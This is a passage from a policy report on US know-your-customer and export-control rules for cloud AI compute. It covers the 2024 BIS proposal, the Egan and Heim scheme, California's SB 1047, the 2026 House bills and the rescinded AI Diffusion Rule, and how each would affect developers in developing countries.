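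Commenters from industry and research organisations agreed that the definition was too broad. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, judged in *CSET IaaS KYC RFI Response* that any model able to write computer code would qualify, including most recent language models. i2Coalition thought that even a program generating telephone numbers to dial could count. It expected that providers would report every foreign customer's AI work just to be safe.

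Feldgoise and Dohmen considered a compute threshold imperfect but probably the best option. BSA (2024), whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, suggested the 10^26 figure from Biden's order. It accepted that this threshold would catch some harmless uses of large clusters and miss powerful smaller models. Feldgoise and Dohmen added that developers were learning to train with less compute and might split a run among several providers, so that each provider would see only a part that fell below the threshold.

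i2Coalition also objected to the way Commerce planned to set the technical conditions. US agencies can issue interpretive rules without public comment, but only to explain existing duties. i2Coalition argued that the technical conditions would decide who had to report, and so would create new duties. BIS weakened its own position by calling the Secretary's determinations "binding". It did invite comments on the definition and on the process for updating it, but commenters had no actual numbers to respond to.

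Providers also said they could not see what they would have to report. i2Coalition wrote that providers had no means of monitoring customers' workloads and lacked the staff to judge an AI model, and asked BIS to let them rely on customers' own declarations. The US-China Business Council (USCBC) likewise said the rule would require companies to report more than they could feasibly know. These complaints are stronger for a model's capabilities and a customer's security practices than for the size of a training run, because a provider's invoices show how many chip-hours a customer has bought. A customer could easily falsify a declaration, but the provider could compare the declared size with the bill.

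The legal objection may have been the hardest to answer. In the *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), eleven trade associations pointed out that the Stored Communications Act bars cloud companies from disclosing customer records without legal process, such as a court order. A regulation cannot override an act of Congress. BSA proposed making customers report directly to Commerce instead. That would avoid the conflict and get the information from the party that has it, but Commerce would find it harder to punish a foreign developer than a US provider.

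Feldgoise and Dohmen also questioned the purpose of the reporting duty. They supported the identity checks but thought BIS had not explained why it wanted to monitor training more than the use of finished models. A hacker can download an existing model, as criminals had recently done with Meta's Llama 2, and run it on a few rented chips without triggering a report. The criticism is persuasive if the aim is to stop hackers. Reports on large training runs would be more useful to a government that wanted to know which foreign companies were building advanced AI, but BIS did not give that as its reason.

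Several commenters feared that the duty would drive customers away, because foreign developers might not want the US government to have details of their models and could rent from a non-American cloud instead. Feldgoise and Dohmen therefore recommended postponing the AI reports until allies had adopted similar rules. The trade associations asked Commerce to separate the AI clause from the rest of the proposal and consider limiting it to "countries of concern". The US Chamber of Commerce, one of the eleven associations, wanted the same limit for the identity checks.

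### Blocking a person or a country

Special measures would let the Secretary prohibit or set conditions on the accounts that US providers open or maintain for certain foreigners. The proposal sets no minimum amount of compute for these measures, so they could apply to a customer with one small server.

| | Training report | Special measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | A large training run | Use of US cloud services for malicious cyber activity |
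| Compute threshold | Left to Commerce; 10^26 operations in the interim | None |
| Who comes under it | The foreign developer of the model | One foreign person, or everyone in a country |
| Direct effect | Disclosure to the US government | Conditions on an account, or no account |

The Secretary can act against an individual or company only after finding reasonable grounds to conclude that it has a "pattern of conduct" of obtaining US cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or of selling services that others use in this way. To act against a country, the Secretary must find that it has a "significant number" of such buyers or sellers. The draft sets no threshold for "significant." After that finding, the measure can cover any foreign person in the country, including people who have done nothing wrong.

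The draft defines malicious cyber-enabled activity as unauthorised attempts to compromise or impair computer systems, networks or the information on them. Training a large model does not meet this definition, so the Secretary could not use this clause to block a developer merely for training one.

A report could also lead Commerce to assess whether foreigners are likely to use the provider's services to train large models with potential uses in hacking. Commerce can then recommend remedies to the provider or send a transaction for review under its separate powers over information technology, which include prohibiting transactions.

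Before imposing a special measure, the Secretary has to consult the heads of six departments and agencies, including the State Department and the Treasury, and weigh a list of factors. For a country, the list includes:

- evidence that hackers have obtained US services from sellers there, including resellers
- how much malicious cyber activity comes from the country
- whether it has a mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States, and how easily US investigators have obtained information there

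The treaty factor could count against developing countries. These treaties commit governments to help each other collect evidence for criminal cases. The United States has them with some developing countries, including India, Nigeria and South Africa, but with few of the poorest. A country with an overstretched police force may also be slow to answer American requests, even if it isn't trying to shelter anyone.

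For a person or company, the Secretary must consider how far it uses or supplies US services for hacking, how much legitimate business its services support, and whether a milder response would be enough. The draft does not list the last factor for countries. When choosing a measure against a country or person, the Secretary must also weigh the competitive harm to US providers, the effect on legitimate business with the target, and the consequences for foreign policy, law enforcement and public health. The Secretary only has to consider these factors, and could still block a whole country after finding that many honest customers would suffer.

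The Secretary would have to publish the reasons in an unclassified document and notify two congressional committees within ten days. A measure would last up to 365 days unless the Secretary extended it. The starting date is unclear. Under one clause, the measure would begin as soon as the Secretary issued the determination, but under another, providers would not have to act for 180 days. BIS gives a third date in its commentary, 30 days after publication.

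The difference could decide whether a developer finishes training its model. Suppose the Secretary found that many hackers were renting American servers through resellers in Bangladesh, and prohibited all accounts there. The Dhaka start-up would lose access to its 16 chips. If it had just begun its 90-day run, it would have ample time to finish within 180 days, but a 30-day limit would leave it with a partly trained model and no American provider able to take over the job.

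The start-up would also have no right of appeal to Commerce. The draft does not require the Secretary to warn customers or hear from them before deciding, or to consider later requests to lift the measure. By contrast, a provider accused of breaking the rules receives a written explanation of any proposed fine and has 30 days to contest it. A blocked customer could try suing in an American court since, as i2Coalition noted, courts can review how agencies use these emergency powers. But few start-ups could afford to sue, and a 90-day training run would probably be lost long before a judgment.

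BSA accepted that special measures might be necessary in rare cases, but wanted the Secretary to try other options first. It proposed two more factors: whether the government had exhausted diplomacy, and whether a ban would push customers to foreign clouds, where American investigators would find malicious activity harder to detect and disrupt. The diplomacy factor could help a developing country by giving its government time to act against careless resellers, but neither factor would give an individual customer a hearing.

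Some of the companies and groups that commented in 2021 doubted that special measures would work, and others asked Commerce to use its existing powers instead. BIS replied that it had drawn on the Treasury's sanctions procedures, among other sources.

### What remains of the proposal

BIS took comments until 29 April 2024 but did not issue a final rule before Biden left office. On 20 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked Order 14110, including its reporting clause and its interim test.

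Trump left his own 2021 order, Order 13984, in place. In a 2026 Federal Register notice, he extended the cyber emergency for a year beyond 1 April 2026. The notice lists Order 13984 among the steps taken under the emergency and marks only Order 14110 as revoked.

The proposal seems to be dormant. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry on an unofficial site that follows federal regulations, listed no matching final rule in February 2026. There is no sign that Commerce finalised or formally withdrew the proposal between then and December 2026. Until it is finalised, the proposal does not require US cloud providers to identify foreign customers or report their training runs, and it does not allow the Secretary to impose special measures.

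Commerce could still revive parts of the proposal. Order 13984 still provides a legal basis for special measures and for identity checks by US providers, and an agency may finalise an old proposal, though major changes usually require another round of comments. The duty to report training runs would need a new legal basis. The duties on foreign resellers would be open to challenge because BIS based them largely on Order 14110.

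## Narrower designs: a research proposal and a vetoed California bill

The 2024 proposal would require US cloud providers to identify every foreign customer, even one that rents a single small server. Under other designs, providers would check only customers that rent enough compute to train the largest models, wherever they come from. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim published one such design as a research proposal in October 2023. The California legislature passed another in August 2024 as part of an AI safety bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later. Supporters expect this approach to burden a few wealthy companies and leave almost everyone else alone, which would include most latecomer developers.

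### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim would initially set the threshold at the amount of compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models of the time. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold in Biden's order, which was issued the same month as their proposal. 6,500 H100s could complete that many operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, and reason that anyone operating on that scale can absorb the cost of compliance.

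Providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and convert them into operations. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

This way of counting makes the threshold easier to reach than it looks. Developers experiment before the final training run, and Egan and Heim note that their total use may be two to four times the compute of that run. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the threshold. Its developer could use between 1.3 and 2.5 × 10^25 in total, and so might have to pass the checks. The scheme also sets no time limit for adding up operations. A company that kept 1,000 H100s busy at 40% utilisation would reach the threshold in about 19 months, even if it used them mostly to run a finished model for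 its own users. Egan and Heim aim the scheme at training, but acknowledge that a provider cannot always tell training from running a model.

The provider would collect more information than the 2024 proposal would require, including the names of directors and board members, the home addresses and government identity numbers of key staff and owners, and a general description of what the compute is for. It would check these details against official registers, watch for unexpected changes in use, and record which customers it served or refused.

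A new unit in the Commerce Department would set the threshold, review it regularly with industry and punish providers that ignored the rules. It could also order a provider to pause or end service to a customer that violated the scheme. Providers would have to report "high-risk" customers, as defined by the government. Possible signs of high risk include unclear funding, a director who works at a research institution in a "country of concern", and heavy data traffic to or from such a country. A customer might also count as high-risk if it came from a country on the high-risk list of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering. In August 2023 that list consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

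Nationality therefore matters in this scheme once a customer is large enough. A laboratory in Hanoi could pass every identity check and still be reported to the US government if its director also held a post at a Chinese university.

Egan and Heim offered the scheme as an alternative to a blanket ban, such as the House bill of July 2023 that would have prohibited support for remote use of controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau. They argued that such a ban would reduce US cloud providers' market share and encourage China to build its own capacity or rent elsewhere, even though a few chips in Chinese hands posed no strategic threat. Their scheme would require a licence only when a company on the Entity List wanted compute above the threshold. A small Chinese start-up could keep renting, and so could a customer as large as Tencent unless the US government listed it, though the provider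 would probably have to report Tencent.

The argument relies on officials acting quickly. A provider can end a customer's access at any time, but it cannot take back weights that the customer has already downloaded. If the government needed four months to study a report, a 90-day training run would be over.

Egan and Heim accept that the scheme would miss dangerous models that need little compute, including some that had already raised concerns about biochemical weapons. They also expect some customers to hide behind shell companies, and worry that a new regulator would know less than the companies it oversaw. Their history of bank regulation suggests that rules alone achieve little. US banks largely ignored a reporting duty for more than a decade, until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985.

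### What providers could verify and enforce

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Egan and six colleagues, examines which tasks a provider could perform in practice. It covers only frontier developers and takes no position on checking all foreign customers. The table summarises its judgments, which are based on the technology of early 2024.

| Task | Feasible? |
|---|---|
| Keep records of customers and their use | Yes, providers already do |
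| Verify the identity of very large customers | Probably, with a rigorous process |
| Estimate the operations in a large training run | Yes |
| Tell a large training run from other work | Probably |
| Check which data or safety tests a developer used | Not without seeing its code or data |
| Cut off a customer's account | Yes, providers already do |
| Block one particular model | Not without seeing the customer's code or data |

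A check could begin with the customer declaring what it plans to train. Suppose a developer rents enough compute for a run of 10^26 operations but says it will train several smaller models. The provider would compare chip use and network traffic with that statement, ask for an explanation if they did not match, and refer the case to the government if the explanation was inadequate. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that providers could report only suspected violations, which would give the government much less information about ordinary customers than the reports in the 2024 proposal would.

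Some of the paper's other suggestions could delay innocent developers. A provider might withhold compute until the developer proved it had notified the government of a large run, or restrict a customer's access during an investigation. The paper therefore recommends a process for appeals and corrective action. The 2024 proposal gives blocked customers no such process.

The checks would also work better on developers that rent computing power than on those that own their data centres. An AI company with its own chips would be verifying itself, so *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes whistleblower schemes and possibly direct inspections. Without such measures, a laboratory renting chips abroad could face closer scrutiny than Google, which owns its data centres.

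### California's rules for large clusters

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, dealt mainly with the companies that develop the largest models, but one section placed duties on anyone operating a "computing cluster". The bill defined a cluster by the same peak speed and network speed as Biden's order, so the minimum was again about 50,500 or 101,000 H100s, depending on the number format.

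The operator's duties applied when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model". This meant a model that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud prices. Adapting an existing covered model also counted if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. For each such customer, the operator had to:

- obtain its identity, email address, telephone number, and means and source of payment
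- ask for its business purpose
- assess whether it intended to train a covered model
- keep the internet addresses it used, with the date and time of each visit

The bill would have required the operator to validate the information and repeat the assessment before each later job of that size by the same customer. The operator would also have had to keep records of its compliance for seven years and show them to the state's Attorney General on request. It would not have had to notify anyone in advance or wait for permission.

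The bill did not require operators to identify a customer's beneficial owners. This omission would have made screening quicker for a developer with investors in several countries, but a shell company with a bank account and a working phone could probably have met the requirements. The fines were also small for contracts of this size: up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations. Operators would have had little reason to reject doubtful customers or investigate them thoroughly.

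The bill would also have required operators to be able to promptly shut down any resources a customer was using to train or operate models. An earlier version covered only resources used to train a covered model, according to the June summary in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). Under the final wording, a developer could have lost both its training run and the service it provided to users. The section did not specify when an operator should use this power, although the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction.

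The June version would have required cluster operators to publish uniform prices and barred them from unlawful discrimination in price or access. The final text lacks these customer protections, which might have helped a foreign developer that an operator refused without a good reason.

The digital rights group EFF (2024) objected in March to operators collecting personal information under the bill and keeping it for seven years. The bill's final text let an operator ask a corporate customer for company contact details instead of information about an individual.

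In explaining his veto, Newsom objected to the bill's focus on size. He warned that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could create a "false sense of security", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported. Both objections suggest he wanted rules based on how people use a model, which cloud providers are badly placed to observe.

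A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a successor bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, according to *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025). SB 53 regulates developers and has no section on identifying customers of computing clusters.

### Checking by size or by nationality

The two narrower designs treat domestic and foreign customers alike at the point of identification.

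| | 2024 federal proposal | Egan and Heim | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers to identify | All foreign customers | Very large customers | Very large customers |
| Threshold for identification | None | About 2 × 10^25 operations at first | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million |
| Beneficial owners | Yes | Yes | No |
| Information sent to the government | Yearly certifications, reports on large runs | Reports on high-risk customers | Compliance records, on request |

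A provider can establish size much more easily than nationality, since a foreign customer can claim to be American. This weakens one of the main objections to the 2024 proposal, that providers would have to investigate everyone to find the foreigners. Under a rule based on size, a provider could safely ignore the Dhaka start-up that needs 16 H100s.

A rule that covers only foreigners also misses dangerous models that Americans develop, so *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends extending identity checks to domestic frontier developers. But the US government has stronger legal powers over foreigners. A president can regulate dealings with them under a declared national emergency, and both executive orders behind the 2024 proposal relied on this power. According to the paper, comprehensive oversight of domestic customers would probably require new legislation.

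### Would a high threshold spare latecomers?

Egan and Heim's compute threshold and the one in California's bill would each have spared nearly all developers from countries without a frontier company in 2024. The largest known model from such a country, Aramco's Metabrain, took about half as much compute as Egan and Heim's threshold and a ninth as much as California's. If Aramco had rented all its compute from one provider, its experiments might still have pushed its total over Egan and Heim's threshold.

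The protection weakens if a threshold stays fixed while training runs grow. Egan and Heim wrote that training compute was doubling every six to twelve months, which would bring more developers under the scheme. The table shows how long two developers would take to reach each threshold if their runs grew at that rate.

| Current training run | Time to 2 × 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 4 to 9 years | 5½ to 11 years |
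| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 10 to 20 months | 2 to 4 years |

The start-up in Dhaka has little to worry about for several years, but a national laboratory training the larger model could reach the lower threshold with its next generation of models.

Egan and Heim propose reviewing the threshold regularly. This would not necessarily help latecomers, because a review could lower the threshold as well as raise it. If better algorithms made it possible to match GPT-4 with a tenth of the compute, a government worried about GPT-4's abilities would have reason to cut the threshold to a tenth of its earlier level. Developers that had never come near the frontier would then have to pass the checks.

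SB 1047's cost requirement offered firmer protection. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million minimum, apart from adjustments for inflation. A run of 10^26 operations costs nearly $200 million at standard H100 prices. If those prices fell by three-quarters, the same run would cost about $50 million and no longer meet the definition, and $100 million would buy about 2 × 10^26 operations. However cheap compute became, anyone training a model for less than $100 million would stay exempt, including latecomers with modest budgets and developers of dangerous models.

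Providers could also undo the benefit of a high threshold by screening every customer as a precaution. Egan and Heim think this is unlikely to be a problem because they expect most customers to be far below the threshold or well above it. They add that an order worth tens of millions of dollars normally involves a sales team, which already investigates whether the customer can pay. Both points are plausible for single training runs but less convincing for a mid-sized company whose total use rises month after month, since the provider would want to finish its checks long before it had to cut off a paying customer.

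Egan and Heim suggest a way to combine the threshold with the 2021 order on foreign customers. Providers would apply light checks to all customers and investigate those above the threshold in depth. The Dhaka start-up would still be screened, but less thoroughly. *Governing Through the Cloud* also allows for attention to smaller users, noting that compute below the threshold could reveal "problematic trends", for example in particular regions.

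The third weakness is that a customer can split a training run among several providers. Banks call this tactic "structuring" when clients divide large cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. *Governing Through the Cloud* answers that each new generation of models needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is set just above the compute used for current models, a developer of the next generation would need more than ten providers, and few companies can supply clusters of that size.

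The arithmetic depends on keeping the threshold close to the frontier. To stay below a fixed threshold of 10^26 at each provider, a developer would need only five providers for a run the size of Grok-3's, at 4.6 × 10^26, and two for a run of 1.5 × 10^26. It could train for a month with one company and then move the partly trained weights to the next, so it would not have to link the data centres.

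To catch this, *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that providers track how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total. A customer that rents 32,000 H100s for 30 days reaches only a third of 10^26 operations, but the cluster is large enough to reach the full amount in 90 days. The same test would flag a developer that used the cluster to train the 70-billion-parameter model in six days.

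Egan and Heim would also let providers compare customer lists. They suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the others. US competition law may restrict such exchanges, so Egan and Heim ask the government to publish guidance. Sharing would help uncover training runs split between providers, but only if providers include customers below the threshold. A start-up that used free credits from three clouds to save money could attract questions because its usage resembled evasion.

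### Identification duties in the 2026 bills

At least one congressional draft from 2026 returns to checking foreign customers of every size, and would do so outside the export-control system. The U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), a draft by Representative Josh Gottheimer, would make US cloud providers verify all their foreign customers. Its title refers to training AI models, but it contains no compute threshold.

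A provider would have to send its verification to the intelligence agencies and the federal cybersecurity agency if an entity associated with a "specified foreign entity" used its service. The term comes from tax law and mainly covers companies tied to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The draft does not define "associated", so a start-up in a developing country with a Chinese investor might qualify. Commerce would have to block a customer from such an entity if it found the customer using the service for malicious cyber activity. The draft also orders a study of whether providers could screen out suspect customers in advance. Such screening could delay other customers.

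A better-known bill on frontier AI, the *FRONTIER Act*, concentrates on developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in the U.S. House in July 2026. It would make large developers publish safety plans and hire independent auditors. A developer counts as large if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI within three years. The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them.

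According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, it would also create a public register of large developers and require them to disclose their beneficial owners. Commerce would thus learn who owned a developer without involving its cloud provider, much as BSA had suggested for the training reports in 2024. However, few latecomers spend enough to qualify as large developers.

The European Union's AI Act also focuses on developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, and places the resulting duties on the company that offers the model. It does not require a cloud provider to identify the customers who rent its chips.

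## The AI Diffusion Rule: country quotas for chips, 2025

A week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule limited how many advanced American chips each country could import and left data-centre operators to find out who was using the chips, rather than making cloud providers identify their customers. It was an interim final rule, so it took legal effect while BIS was still collecting comments. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply.

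BIS reasoned that only large clusters can train the most advanced models, so it could control who trained them by controlling where the clusters were located. It also worried about Chinese companies buying chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was needed. It had required licences for chip sales to some Middle Eastern countries, including the United Arab Emirates, since 2023, but negotiating each deal separately was slow. *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025) reports that the Emirati company G42 obtained Nvidia chips only after months of talks, in which it agreed to remove its Huawei equipment and sell its stakes in Chinese firms. Officials wanted a standard procedure to replace such negotiations.

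### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but waived or eased it for most destinations. Commentators called the resulting groups of countries tiers. The table gives examples by World Bank income group at the time.

| Tier | Treatment | High-income members | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and 18 partners | No quota | All of them | None |
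| Middle tier | National quota | Singapore, Switzerland, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia | Malaysia, Indonesia, India, Bangladesh, Kenya, Malawi |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | Licences normally refused | Russia, Macau | China, Iran, Somalia, South Sudan |

The 18 partners were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Norway and ten members of the European Union. BIS chose them because they had safeguards against technology diversion and companies likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Income was not a criterion, but no developing country qualified. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the think tank CSIS (Harithas, 2025), suggests that even dependable allies were excluded if they lacked the capacity to enforce export controls, which would generally count against poorer countries.

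Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts about 120 countries with quotas. Each had the same quota, whatever its size, so India could have imported about one H100 for every 29,000 people and Estonia one for every 27.

### Quotas and ways around them

The national quota was 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027, enough for about 50,000 H100s. A government could get up to double that amount by giving the United States assurances about protecting the chips. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its quota and refuse them afterwards.

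Companies could also import chips into a middle-tier country in three ways that did not use up its quota.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Individual licence | Any company without a parent in an arms-embargoed country | About 50,000 per country, shared by all applicants |
| Small order | The same companies | About 1,700 per recipient per calendar year |
| National validated end user | The same companies, after approval by BIS | Per company in each country: 100,000 by the end of 2025, 270,000 by the end of 2026, 320,000 in 2027 |
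| Universal validated end user | Companies from the United States and the 18 partners, after approval | 7% of the company's own AI computing power in any one country, 25% in all middle-tier countries together |

The allowance for small orders was 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s. With that many chips, a developer could train a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens in about three and a half months, and it could buy as many again the next January. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the exporter had to send BIS the certificate. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough to qualify, especially those from universities and medical institutions.

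However, the allowance covered only direct sales to the final owner, not sales through distributors, and this was a drawback for small buyers. A university in Kampala that normally bought its computers from a local dealer would have had to find an exporter willing to sell to it directly, or apply for a licence.

BIS intended the national quota to support any model "short of the frontier". Yet a country that put its entire quota into one cluster could have completed a training run of 10^26 operations in about two months at 40% utilisation. In practice, several companies would have shared the quota, and the rule had separate controls on the weights of the largest models.

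CSIS criticised the quotas for allowing fewer chips as chips improved. The same 790 million TPP would cover about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,000 of its later GB300s. This criticism overstates the loss, because the smaller number of chips would provide the same computing power. Middle-tier countries would have fallen behind only in relative terms, as developers elsewhere built larger clusters. BIS planned for this gap by setting the limits for national validated end users about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

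### Becoming an approved operator

A validated end user is a company that BIS has vetted in advance, so suppliers can ship to it without a new licence each time. The owner of the chips had to apply, and any other company that operated them needed approval too.

A universal validated end user, such as a large American cloud company, could build data centers in most of the world under a single approval, while a national validated end user needed separate approval for each country. American companies with universal status had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. BIS said it would decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days, but set no deadline for applications for national status.

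Both types had to meet the US government's strictest security standard for unclassified cloud systems and keep guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. They also had to remove advanced chips and networking equipment made by Chinese companies from their supply chains. Large American cloud providers already met many of the security requirements, according to CSIS, while many middle-tier companies had installed Chinese networking equipment because it was cheap.

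A middle-tier company's eligibility also depended on its own government. Under one clause, the United States "may" seek government assurances before approving a national validated end user, but another clause made an arrangement between the two governments a condition of eligibility. Under the second clause, a company that met every security requirement could still have been ineligible because its government had no agreement with Washington.

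### What the rule required for remote customers

The main restriction on renting applied to closed models (those whose weights the developer does not publish) trained with 10^26 operations or more. An approved operator needed BIS's permission to train such a model for a company headquartered outside the United States and the 18 partners, but it could let the same company train smaller models or run finished ones. BIS said in the preamble that the rule placed no new restrictions on using advanced models through applications or programming interfaces.

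To receive chips without a licence, buyers in partner countries had to certify that they would observe the same limit on training for outsiders. The exporter had to send BIS the certificate only for buyers receiving at least 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

BIS added a "red flag" for American providers to its guidance on suspicious transactions. If a customer from outside the partner countries wanted to train a closed model of this size, the provider was to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer that it needed one. BIS would normally refuse the application. A laboratory in Nairobi could therefore have trained a very large model on machines in Virginia, but it probably could not have taken the weights home unless it published them. The rule exempted open weights.

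The Bureau of Industry and Security let approved operators decide most of how they screened customers, but required them to carry out "end user due diligence", log use of their systems and keep records for five years. Operators were also responsible for preventing Chinese military or intelligence bodies from using their systems, and for preventing anyone from using them for unlawful surveillance or other human rights abuses. To apply the training limit, an operator needed to know the size of the training run and where the customer and its ultimate parent had their headquarters.

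The rule did not list the documents an operator should collect, set an ownership percentage for identifying beneficial owners, or give refused customers any right to redress. The 2024 proposal covered all three in some form. Under the rule, an operator could have designed lighter checks for small customers. It could also have turned away anyone whose ownership was hard to establish, because BIS could revoke its status for breaking the rules.

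National validated end users also had to report their customers to BIS, which universal ones did not. They had to submit a list of current and potential customers when they applied, unless this was illegal or there were other exceptional circumstances, and a list of current customers every six months. If the Dhaka start-up from the earlier examples had rented from an approved Bangladeshi operator, the operator would have given its name to the US government, whereas an approved American company with a data centre in the same city would not routinely have done so.

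The 10^26 limit also left a large gap in controls on Chinese customers. A Chinese company could rent computing power from an approved operator for smaller training runs or to run its models, if no other export control applied. The White House said this was a deliberate balance, meant to prevent the training of advanced AI while allowing ordinary uses such as banking.

### Owning or renting

The quotas applied to imported chips, so a developer in a middle-tier country could rent computing time from a data centre in the United States without using any of its country's quota. A company that wanted to offer the same service locally faced a limit on the chips it could import.

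Suppose a Bangladeshi cloud company wanted 5,000 H100s. It could buy them in small orders over three calendar years, or all at once under a licence that would use a tenth of Bangladesh's quota. The licence would require a firm purchase order, which could be conditional on approval, and the company would normally have a year to import the chips. An American cloud company with universal status could bring in 5,000 chips without using any of the quota, as long as they fitted within its own 7% limit.

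Winter-Levy writes that US officials wanted American cloud providers to act as gatekeepers for AI in these countries. The rule favoured renting from those providers over owning chips, but the effect on most latecomer developers would probably have been small. The Dhaka start-up's 16 H100s are about 1% of the small-order allowance, and it would rent them anyway because buying them costs far more than renting them for one training run.

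National laboratories and local cloud companies had more to lose. A laboratory that wanted its own cluster of several thousand chips would have had to get a licence or wait. Local cloud companies would have found it harder to grow, which could have left developers with fewer providers that accepted local currency or kept data in the country.

CSIS expected the rule to hurt Malaysia more than any other country. Malaysia's data-centre capacity was on course to rise from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, much of it for foreign customers, including the Chinese company ByteDance. But some middle-tier countries would have gained, because the rule would have made small orders easier in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, where every purchase of advanced chips had previously required a licence.

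### Objections and the drafters' defence

Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule. Winter-Levy reports that Oracle called it "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry". Both companies stood to lose sales, and Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, an investment that CSIS thought would probably put the company over the 7% limit. They also argued that middle-tier countries would turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei and Alibaba instead of accepting American conditions.

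US officials answered that China had no chips to spare. Chinese companies were still smuggling and stockpiling Western chips for use at home, and Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data centre abroad with its own advanced chips. This was a good answer in 2025, but it depended on China making fewer chips than it needed at home. Winter-Levy accepted that American leverage might weaken as Chinese production caught up with demand.

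Allies objected to the list of partners, which left out 17 of the European Union's 27 members and 19 of NATO's 32, including Poland and the Baltic states. The European Commission said on the day of the rule's release that selling chips to EU members was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) saw the rule as the beginning of a "two-tiered world order", in which a few countries would dominate the rest through AI. The drafters replied that the rule affected only frontier AI, and that other countries could still use the best American models remotely and train smaller ones themselves. CSIS conceded that few middle-tier countries could seriously contend to build frontier models, but argued that telling them "you are not allowed to try" would still cause resentment. It expected some of them to cooperate on their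 own AI systems or rely more on open models, many of them Chinese.

The rule also had supporters in both parties. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, praised its approach. The House committee on competition with China urged the administration to go ahead with it.

### Withdrawal

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement officials not to apply it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have burdened companies, stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The Associated Press's *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports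 to foreign markets* (2025) described the decision as a response to complaints from the technology industry and foreign governments.

The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed it on 19 November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that the government never enforced it. The worldwide licence requirement ended, and the earlier requirements for particular groups of countries returned with five countries added, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

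Because BIS never enforced the quotas, nobody can measure how many developers would have switched from owning chips to renting them, or how much business Malaysia would have lost. The forecasts came from people who read the rule in its first weeks, and some of them stood to gain financially if it failed.

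## Extending export controls to remote use, 2025 and 2026

With the AI Diffusion Rule gone, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent them in most cases. The gap dates from 2009, when BIS decided that renting out computing power was not an export. In three documents issued between May 2025 and May 2026, BIS considered who a customer was as well as where the chips were. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to put such rentals under export controls.

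### Why renting was not an export

In October 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether selling computing time over the internet fell under US export rules. BIS (2009) answered that it did not, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the customer. The customer only sends data to the provider's computers and receives results.

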